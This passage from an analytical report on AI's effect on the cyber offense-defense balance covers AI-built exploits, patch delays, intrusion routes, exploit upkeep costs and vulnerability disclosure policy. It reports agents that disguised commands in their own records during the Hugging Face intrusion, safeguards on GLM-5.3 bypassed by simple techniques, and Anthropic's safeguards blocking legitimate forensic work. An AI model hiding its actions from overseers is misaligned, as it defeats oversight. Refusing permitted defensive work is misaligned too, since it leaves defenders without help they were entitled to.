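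They repeated the test with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, this time without source code. An exploit counted only if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table shows results for the two strongest models.

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash from the intended flaw | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8 | 2 |
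| Windows: crash from the intended flaw | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. It was also more consistent than the other models. In 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, it produced the crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in AI charges, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues call them full chains because each had to get past several of the kernel's protections. However, they work only for an attacker who can already run a program on the machine. The Firefox exploits are only a first step, because the researchers again tested the engine without the browser's sandbox.

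The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of first fixing the flaws rated most likely to be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one rated unlikely to gain full control of the machine. An organization that fixes low-rated flaws last may be leaving some open that AI can exploit within hours.

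Xiao and colleagues conclude that money and access to a model are now the main limits on n-day attacks, which goes a little further than their test supports. They acknowledge that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and only Mythos Preview could complete the Windows work in their test.

But attackers have since used the method. In November 2026, Google and Mandiant reported an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

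### Patching in two days or in sixty

The speed of these exploits matters most to organisations that patch at a moderate pace. Suppose three offices install Microsoft's monthly fixes after 2, 11 and 60 days. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for organisations, typically takes 11 days to force a restart. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from two months of kernel patches, so assume four flaws a month are usable.

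The table shows when an attacker could use at least one of them. In the middle column, an exploit takes 30 days to build, as it often did before AI, and in the last column it takes one day.

| Office installs fixes after | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Never | 1 day a month |
| 11 days | Never | 10 days a month |
| 60 days | Always, with 4 flaws to choose from | Always, with about 8 flaws to choose from |

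Attackers could always get into the office that takes sixty days to patch, so AI gives them more options there but little new access. The office that patches in eleven days used to be out of reach of n-days, but is now exposed to them a third of the time. An agency that can wait a few weeks may no longer need a zero-day to get into it.

The two-day office is exposed to these flaws one day a month. A patient attacker could prepare everything else in advance and attack on that day. But the flaws only raise an attacker's permissions, so the attacker would also need a way in on the same day. If getting in takes a zero-day, the attacker still needs zero-days for this office, but fewer of them.

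Most organisations take much closer to sixty days than two days to fix a critical flaw. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, in which the average time to fully fix a critical flaw rose from 32 days to 43. But according to data from the security company Rapid7, 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

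Even users who patch quickly can't install a fix before the maker releases it. Firefox's source code is public, and the fixes in Anthropic's test appeared there a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. With that gap, if an attacker needs one day to build an exploit from the fix, someone who updates two days after the release is exposed for 20 days, and someone who takes 60 days is exposed for 78.

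During those 19 days, Mozilla knows about the flaw, so it is no longer a zero-day, but users are as unprotected as if it were. An attacker would first have to work out which of the project's many changes fixed a security flaw, whereas Xiao and colleagues gave the models those changes. Mozilla has also begun releasing small updates roughly every week instead of every month, which should get fixes to users sooner.

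When AI helps developers fix more flaws at once, it also gives attackers more patches to study. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, which protected users who updated, but attackers could study the fixes to learn how to target those who hadn't. If only one in ten led to a usable exploit, attackers would have 27. Fixing flaws faster can therefore make zero-days scarcer while making users who update slowly easier to attack, unless users also install the fixes faster.

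### A zero-day in criminal hands

Attackers also use AI to find zero-days, even though n-days have become cheaper. In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented that.

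HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the attackers as a criminal group and the target as a popular open-source system administration tool, which Google chose not to name. The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. The Atlantic Council's article says the flaw would have worked across Google products, which is hard to reconcile with HotHardware's account.

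The type of flaw is one reason to suspect AI. The tool's code contained a fixed assumption about what it could trust. Such a mistake may not crash the program, so traditional automated tools can easily miss it. A language model can read the code and detect that the assumption conflicts with what the program is meant to do. A skilled person can too, so the flaw is consistent with Google's belief but does not prove it.

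Two-factor authentication is usually an obstacle only to attackers who already have the password, so the group presumably meant to combine the zero-day with stolen passwords. The group probably did not need a zero-day, because criminals who want many victims can choose the ones who are slow to patch. AI gave the group another option. Its attack would have raised the number of zero-days in use, but would have been little evidence of how much the group relied on them.

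### Other ways in

Most intrusions that investigators can trace begin without an exploit for a catalogued flaw. The table shows how attackers first got in, using shares from Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 2024 shares where available. The 2024 share for exploits comes from Pesoli and colleagues.

| First way in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a catalogued flaw | 33% | 32% |
| Deception by phone | – | 11% |
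| Access that another group had already gained | 8% | 10% |
| Stolen login details | 16% | 9% |
| Hijacked websites and malicious adverts | – | 8% |
| Deception by email | 14% | 6% |
| Insiders | 5% | 6% |
| Another organisation's accounts or systems | – | 5% |
| Other | – | 13% |

Exploits were the most common way in, accounting for 32% of intrusions. That figure includes both zero-days and n-days, so the share that began with a zero-day must be smaller.

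Verizon found a similar share for exploits in a larger set of cases. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches it analysed, up from 20% a year earlier (Security Point Break, 2026). Stolen login details accounted for 13%, a decline partly due to a change in Verizon's method. The cases date from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so they came before the strongest current models.

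Deception works even when all of an organisation's software is up to date. Mandiant describes a criminal group, UNC3944, that phoned company help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords or changes to two-factor settings. A help desk that agrees gives the caller a valid login. Lures by phone and text message had a 40% higher success rate than lures by email, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

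Attackers can get around a target's defences by going through a supplier. UNC5221, the espionage group that broke into Ivanti gateways, probably also broke into an online software provider. Mandiant traces the intrusion from there to a US government body and a US law firm, where the group looked for files on national security and international trade. Even if the government body had patched all its own systems, it could still have lost data this way.

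Verizon reports third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, compared with Mandiant's 5%, but the two figures measure different things. Verizon counts any breach that involved a third party, while Mandiant counts only cases in which the attacker first got in through another organisation's accounts or systems.

Insiders already have access. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers who had gotten jobs at the companies, but criminals also bribed employees and contractors for their logins.

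These figures don't measure how much any particular attacker relies on zero-days. They cover all kinds of victims, many of which were probably easy to break into. A foreign ministry that checks callers' identities, limits what each account can access and monitors its suppliers may have closed several of these routes. An agency that mostly pursues targets like that could rely on zero-days far more than Mandiant's shares suggest.

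An attacker who can break a target's encryption may not need to get into a device. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) urged operators and suppliers of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should resist quantum computers. The agency's statement, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), refers to recent discoveries by leading AI companies that weaken some of the encryption now in use. American agencies also said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Two days before the NSA's announcement, Schneier had cautioned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that even a sensational research result can be far from breaking real traffic. If a practical method follows, an attacker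 could use it to read stored messages as well as new ones, but would still need access to the device to turn on a microphone or copy files that never cross a network.

### Whether hardening pushes attackers elsewhere

Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers switch to known flaws, stolen logins, deception, insiders or suppliers when one of these is cheaper than developing a new exploit. Hardening should therefore push attackers towards these methods, while cheaper AI-built exploits should have the opposite effect.

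Suppose a series of deceptive phone calls costs $2,000 per office and works one time in five. Each successful break-in costs $10,000 on average. A $50,000 exploit chain that works on ten offices costs $5,000 per office, so the attacker would choose the exploit. If hardening raises the price of the chain to $500,000, or shortens its life so that it works on only one office, the phone calls become cheaper. AI may also make deception cheaper. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that attackers already use language models to tailor messages to individual victims.

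There is reasonable evidence that attackers move from hardened software to easier software. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* reports that Google detected less browser exploitation in 2025 than ever before, while attacks on operating system flaws increased. Business software accounted for a record 48% of the year's zero-days. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google thinks attackers are widening their range of methods and targets as browsers and phones become harder to exploit. Some of the fall in detected browser attacks could also be due to attackers hiding them better.

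Attackers are also deceiving people less by email and more by phone. Email deception fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) links the change to better automatic email filters, which can't stop a phone call.

Attackers in general do not yet appear to be moving from exploits to stolen logins or deception. The share of break-ins that begin with an exploit stayed almost level in Mandiant's data and rose by half in Verizon's, while the share that begin with stolen logins fell in both. If hardening were already causing a shift, the exploit share should have fallen. Verizon's researchers think slow patching contributed more than AI to the rise in exploitation, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

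Both data sets end in 2025, before software makers such as Mozilla began fixing hundreds of flaws at once. They also cover organisations with plenty of unpatched or weakly protected software. An attacker who can't break into Chrome can often exploit the same organisation's gateway instead, which still counts as an exploit.

The effect should appear first among organisations that run mostly hardened software and patch within days. Researchers could follow a fixed group of them and record each year how attackers get in. If passwords, help desks and suppliers account for a growing number of break-ins in that group but not among slower patchers, hardening is probably the cause. Researchers would need the number of break-ins as well as the percentages, because the share involving stolen passwords can rise when exploits stop working, even if attackers steal no more passwords than before.

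## Which attackers can keep access to well-defended targets

Attackers can still break into an organisation that runs hardened software, patches within days and monitors its network. Staying inside for months or years is much harder, because the attacker has to replace exploits as they stop working and get back in each time the defenders remove its access. The table compares four kinds of attacker on the resources this requires. The comparison is rough because none of them publishes what it has.

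| What the attacker needs | Leading intelligence agency | Smaller state | Spyware company | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models | The best public ones, perhaps unreleased ones | Public or open-weight | Public or open-weight | Open-weight, or public ones under a false pretext |
| Computing power | Plenty | Enough for a few targets | As much as customers' fees will cover | Enough for cheap, repeated attacks |
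| Expert staff | Large teams and contractors | Few | A specialised team | Few or none at this level |
| Target software to test on | Almost anything, including rare equipment | Common phones and programs | Every phone version it promises to break into | Whatever it can download |
| Tolerance for losing an exploit | Low in a secret operation, but it has replacements | Low, with few replacements | Moderate, if it can restore service quickly | High |

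AI lets a smaller state with money and a few good engineers attempt work that used to need a large team, but to break into an unusual type of router, it still has to get hold of one. Most attackers also have to choose between a strong model whose provider can watch them and an open-weight model that they can run privately but is usually weaker.

### What a lead in models is worth

An attacker with a better model than the software's maker can find flaws that the maker missed. Suppose one layer of a browser has 20 usable flaws. An older model can find 8 of them and a newer model 12, and the maker fixes everything it finds. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can still use, first if the two sides' findings are unrelated, then if the newer model finds everything the older one does and each model finds the same flaws on every run.

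| Who has the newer model | Usable flaws, unrelated findings | Usable flaws, full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker | 7 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |
| Only the maker | 3 | 0 |

Real models fall between the two columns, since about half of the findings in the Windows test matched another model's. In either column, giving makers early access to a new model moves the attacker from the top row to the bottom one.

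The upkeep formula can put a price on a lead. Suppose a maker with an equally good model needs a month to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to users. A flaw that only the attacker's model can find then lasts for the length of the lead plus that month. For a chain of three parts at $50,000 each, the results are:

| Attacker's lead | Life of each part | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | $1.8 million |
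| 30 days | 2 months | $900,000 |
| 6 months | 7 months | $260,000 |

The first month of the lead saves $900,000 a year, more than the next five months combined. The saving from a long lead is probably smaller than the figures in the table, because attackers also lose exploits to redesigns and exposure.

A 30-day lead is realistic for the United States. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If an American agency spent those weeks searching browsers for flaws, it could find some before the browser makers had the tools to do so. It could also report them to the makers, which would help defenders.

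A government can also cut off defenders' access to a strong model. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, cites the brief federal shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A maker that depends on such a model loses its lead during a shutdown, while an attacker with an open-weight model can keep working.

### Five months of early access

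Project Glasswing deliberately gave software makers a head start. It began in April 2026 with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for participants to use Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

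The lead over attackers who use open-weight models lasted a little under five months. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits without help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Other attackers may not have had to wait that long. Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, comparable to Mythos. But Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits in ExploitBench, so restricting Mythos Preview probably held back exploit building more than the search for flaws.

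Early access helps only if makers use the time to fix what they find. By May, maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws Glasswing had reported to them. Any that remained unpatched in late August were within reach of attackers with GLM-5.3. Anthropic hopes Glasswing will give defenders a permanent advantage, but that would require makers to get a similar head start with each new generation of models and clear the backlog each time.

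Z.ai gave defenders much less time. It delayed the release of GLM-5.3's files by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Serious flaws take about two weeks to patch on average, so a partner would have had to find a flaw almost immediately to fix it before the release.

Z.ai argues for releasing the model widely so that open-source developers and small security teams have strong defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument. When it tried to analyse the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work, and it used Chinese open-weight models instead, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*.

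### What a model half a year behind can do

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the estimate on GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the estimate puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Epoch's score therefore suggests that GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Anthropic's description implies.

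In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that an open-weight model whose weights were released in November matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so those results show how well a model can break in but provide little evidence of whether it could stay hidden.

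More computing power can make up for some of the gap. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. The length of task that models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) instead of two million raised that length from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress at that rate. An attacker with an older model could therefore overcome a six-month gap on some tasks by using more tokens, though the maker can use more too. Adding tokens also has limits, as Claude Opus 4.6's early stall in ExploitGym showed.

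An older model can be enough to build a working exploit when the software's maker has already published the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

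These attacks worked on the newest version of Firefox, so patching quickly would not have protected a well-defended organisation. Limits on each account and good monitoring might still have stopped an intruder from getting much further.

The $1,000 figure excludes most of the initial work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker who needs a new exploit for each update would spend about $52,000 a year on this part of the chain. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla did not know about until the researchers reported it. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so an attacker would now have to find a replacement.

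Chrome held up better. The team spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against it, and none worked. It cautions that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might change that. A criminal group could afford to lose that much on one target only if it expected to earn much more from another.

### The bill for an agency and for a smaller state

Suppose a leading agency and a smaller state each want to keep a three-part chain working against a hardened browser. The agency has a model as good as the browser maker's and pays $100,000 for each part, about twice the earlier figure, because it insists on thorough testing. It can replace a lost part in two weeks.

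The smaller state uses an open-weight model that is six months behind. The maker has already searched its browser with better models and fixed four-fifths of the flaws that the state's model can find. Each search therefore yields a fifth as many flaws, and each part costs five times as much, or $500,000. With fewer staff, the state needs three months to replace a part. Assume parts last five months on average for both attackers.

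| | Leading agency | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each part | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Losses per part per year | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Yearly upkeep by the formula | $720,000 | $3.6 million |
| Time to replace a part | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Share of time the whole chain works | 75% | 24% |
| Yearly cost, counting only parts in use | $650,000 | $2.3 million |
| Cost per day of working access | $2,400 | $25,000 |

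The smaller state pays about ten times as much for each day of access and has no access three days out of four. Cheaper computing would lower its costs but not shorten the gaps, whose length depends mainly on how fast it can build replacements.

These figures are assumptions. The flaws the state finds may last longer than the assumed five months, because they have already survived months of searching by a better model. But the table leaves out the salaries of a permanent team and the cost of staying hidden once inside, which a large agency can more easily afford.

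A smaller state can avoid much of this by buying access from a spyware company. If the company had the state's costs and twelve customers, each customer would pay less than $200,000 a year before the company's profit. But more customers also use the chain more often, and each use risks exposing a flaw. If that risk is 2% and each customer uses the chain 20 times a year, the company will lose a flaw this way almost five times a year, in addition to its ordinary losses. All twelve customers then lose access until the company replaces the flaw. A spyware company can therefore keep giving customers access to well-defended phones only if it can rebuild the chain quickly, and it probably needs spare flaws.

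Criminal groups have less reason to pay for continued access to well-defended targets. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects privately run models to help them with many parts of an attack, with one person managing a team of hacking agents. This would make a group more productive against all its victims, but it could earn the same money from targets that are easier to attack than a foreign ministry with hardened browsers.

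### Organisations with old software and few security staff

Those easier victims make up most of the economy. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Leading-edge organisations, such as the largest technology companies, treat security as essential to their business and can act on new research quickly.

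Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year.

Many of these businesses have escaped attack because they weren't worth an attacker's time. Suppose an attempt to extort a small firm has a one in twenty chance of success, and a success brings in $20,000. The average return is $1,000 per attempt, so a criminal who has to spend $5,000 worth of labour on each one will leave the firm alone. If AI agents can make the attempt for $100, the firm becomes profitable to attack, even though its defences are no worse.

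*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same reasoning. An agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker if it can try thousands of targets and its owner profits from the few successes. The paper explicitly assumes a criminal who wants the largest total profit and doesn't care about any particular victim. Its conclusion therefore can't be applied to an agency that needs to get into one ministry.

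Gains in browser security do not extend to a hospital's old equipment. Healey expects the main benefits of AI defence to go to a "security one percent" with enough money and skill, and to customers protected by large AI and technology companies. Industrial machinery, medical devices, satellites and home routers often fall outside that protection. Good security staff and procedures could not make up for flawed software at the investment bank where Healey worked in January 2003. The bank cut itself off from the internet for a week because of SQL Slammer, a worm that spread through a flaw in Microsoft's software.

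Murphy and Stone think that offence-defence models such as Garfinkel and Dafoe's overlook defenders who don't invest in security, and who therefore get no benefit from a balance that favours investment. Poorly defended organisations can also endanger well-defended ones, since an attacker who can't afford a browser exploit chain can reach a well-defended target through a small supplier that patches once a quarter.

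### The arguments over who gains

Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, but they often have different targets and periods in mind. Schneier, the security expert, expects a few dangerous years, followed by an advantage for defenders. Finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier to him than finding and fixing it, and many systems cannot receive patches. In the longer run, he thinks AI will find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software, and will write more secure code itself. His view depends on software makers shipping those fixes and on old systems eventually being replaced. This is already happening with browsers, but the Windows XP machine in Ellis's airport could remain in use for years.

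Attackers have to deceive and defenders have to detect them. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that language models are good at detection but poor at deception. He expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the target's importance, because more important targets usually have larger networks, which give their defensive models more data to learn from, and because fooling them takes more cunning. If he is right, AI would help criminals against weak victims but do little for spy agencies, and might even harm their operations.

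His examples fit this fairly well. The Chinese group that used Claude Code failed against most of its roughly thirty targets and relied almost entirely on known tools. A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but this took more than a thousand human instructions. A month earlier, other hackers had stolen over fifteen times as much data from the same government without AI.

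The argument depends mainly on models staying bad at deception and original work. Maschmeyer calls these limits intrinsic to language models and says the theory would no longer hold if a different kind of AI replaced them. Since he published the article in April 2026, models have improved a great deal at building exploit chains, which is one kind of original work. There is much less public evidence on whether agents can hide from skilled defenders for months.

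In an August article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Maschmeyer points to the attack on Hugging Face, where AI agents carried out 17,600 actions in four days and gave themselves away. He writes that Hugging Face detected them almost instantly, but the agents had about two days of access before it cut them off. They also had not been told to hide, and some disguised commands in their own records, so models can deceive at least some of those who check their work.

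At a stealthier pace of fifty actions a day, 17,600 actions would take almost a year. This supports Maschmeyer's broader point that an attacker can't easily work as fast as AI allows while being as cautious as a spy.

Maschmeyer names two other conditions: both sides must keep adopting AI, and vendors must patch the flaws it finds. He accepts that attackers may win anyway if patching stays slow.

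Ellis's argument depends on that condition. An attacker who fails 997 times out of a thousand still gets in three times, and trying again costs almost nothing. A defender's mistake can stop a company's payroll or shut down a hospital, so defenders need tests and approvals before they change anything. This argument assumes that failed attempts don't harm the attacker. That is true for a criminal who attacks a thousand firms, but much less true for an agency that tries a thousand times to get into the same ministry, because the defenders can learn from each failure.

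Ellis describes one kind of state attacker that may be able to tolerate being detected and removed. He argues that around 2019 or 2020, Chinese operations stopped putting secrecy first and began breaking into many systems at once, renewing their access when someone detected them. If defenders remove such an intruder after 60 days on average, an intruder that needs a week to get back in has access about 90% of the time, while one that needs another 60 days has access only half the time. Cheap exploits and AI agents that can work around the clock shorten the time needed to return, so AI may help this style of espionage more than the patient kind that Maschmeyer has in mind. A well-defended target could still make each return harder by closing the route the intruder used.

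In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine arguments from earlier research that offense has the advantage and nine that defense does. Lohn considered how AI might affect each argument but did not give an overall verdict.

| Reasons defenders may have the advantage | Reasons attackers may have the advantage |
|---|---|
| They decide how their systems are built | They need only one success |
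| They can recover from attacks | They choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can add resources locally | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defence has to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacking risks escalation | Defence has systematic vulnerabilities |
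| Attackers are illegitimate | Defence has systemic vulnerabilities |

Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer. His method treats each argument separately, so the result depends on how much weight a reader gives each one, and that weight changes with the target. For example, his list includes both the argument that attackers need only one success and the argument that they must get through every defence. The first applies to an organisation where a single flaw leads straight to the data, while the second applies to an up-to-date phone, where an attacker needs an exploitable flaw in each layer and must then avoid detection.

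AI also weakens some of the arguments that defenders have the advantage. Attacks now take less time, and an attacker who can run a thousand agents is no longer clearly outnumbered. But defenders still decide how their systems are built, and AI makes it cheaper for them to rebuild the weak parts. This control may matter most for well-defended targets, whose owners have the money and staff to use it.

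### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

A government that finds a flaw in a product can keep it for its own operations or report it to the maker so that the product's users are protected. US officials weigh these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, thinks the process has to change because AI will soon find a very large number of flaws (Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*).

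Shorter shelf lives do not automatically favour reporting. Suppose an exploit brings in intelligence worth v a month, and a rival with the same flaw would do h worth of harm a month. The flaw lasts L months on average, and the chance that a rival finds it before someone fixes it is p. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, a rival who finds this one can also expect to use it for L months. With F as the cost of building the exploit and preparing the operation, the value of keeping the flaw is:

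Value of keeping = L × (v − p × h) − F

Here is the result if v is $1 million and h is $3 million:

| Average life | Cost of exploit and preparation | Chance a rival finds it first | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | $2 million | 20% | $12.4 million |
| 3 months | $2 million | 20% | −$0.8 million |
| 3 months | $200,000 | 20% | $1 million |
| 3 months | $200,000 | 40% | −$0.8 million |

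When a flaw stays usable for less time, the benefit and the harm of keeping it secret fall by the same proportion. In the second row, this makes reporting the better choice only because the government has less time to recover what it spent on the exploit. In the third row, exploits are cheaper, so keeping the flaw secret is the better choice again. In the last row, rivals have become more likely to find the flaw before the software's maker does, so keeping it secret would be a mistake even if the exploit cost nothing.

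The spread of open-weight models makes that last case more likely, since many governments may be running the same model on the same software. Better tools for software makers lower p, because the maker is then more likely to find the flaw before a rival does. Officials could reasonably decide differently about a flaw in Chrome and a flaw in an old industrial controller.

Speed also matters more. If a flaw is expected to last three months and a committee takes one month to decide, a third of that time is gone before the agency can use it. Outside researchers are also giving makers less time to respond. From February 2027, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, will give makers 60 days before it publishes a flaw, and from January 2028 it will give them 30 days (Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The industry's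 usual period is 90 days, according to Anthropic. If Project Zero finds a flaw that an agency is keeping, the agency could lose it two months sooner under the 30-day deadline than under the usual one.

Reporting a flaw protects people only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix. The US government has promised to help through Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts think the government's promises are overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

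A leading agency can report a flaw more easily than a smaller state can, because it has other ways in and can find a replacement within weeks. A state with only one working exploit chain would lose all its access by reporting any flaw in it. But if the state's own ministries run the same software, keeping the flaw secret leaves them exposed to any rival that finds it, and they may have fewer people watching for intruders.
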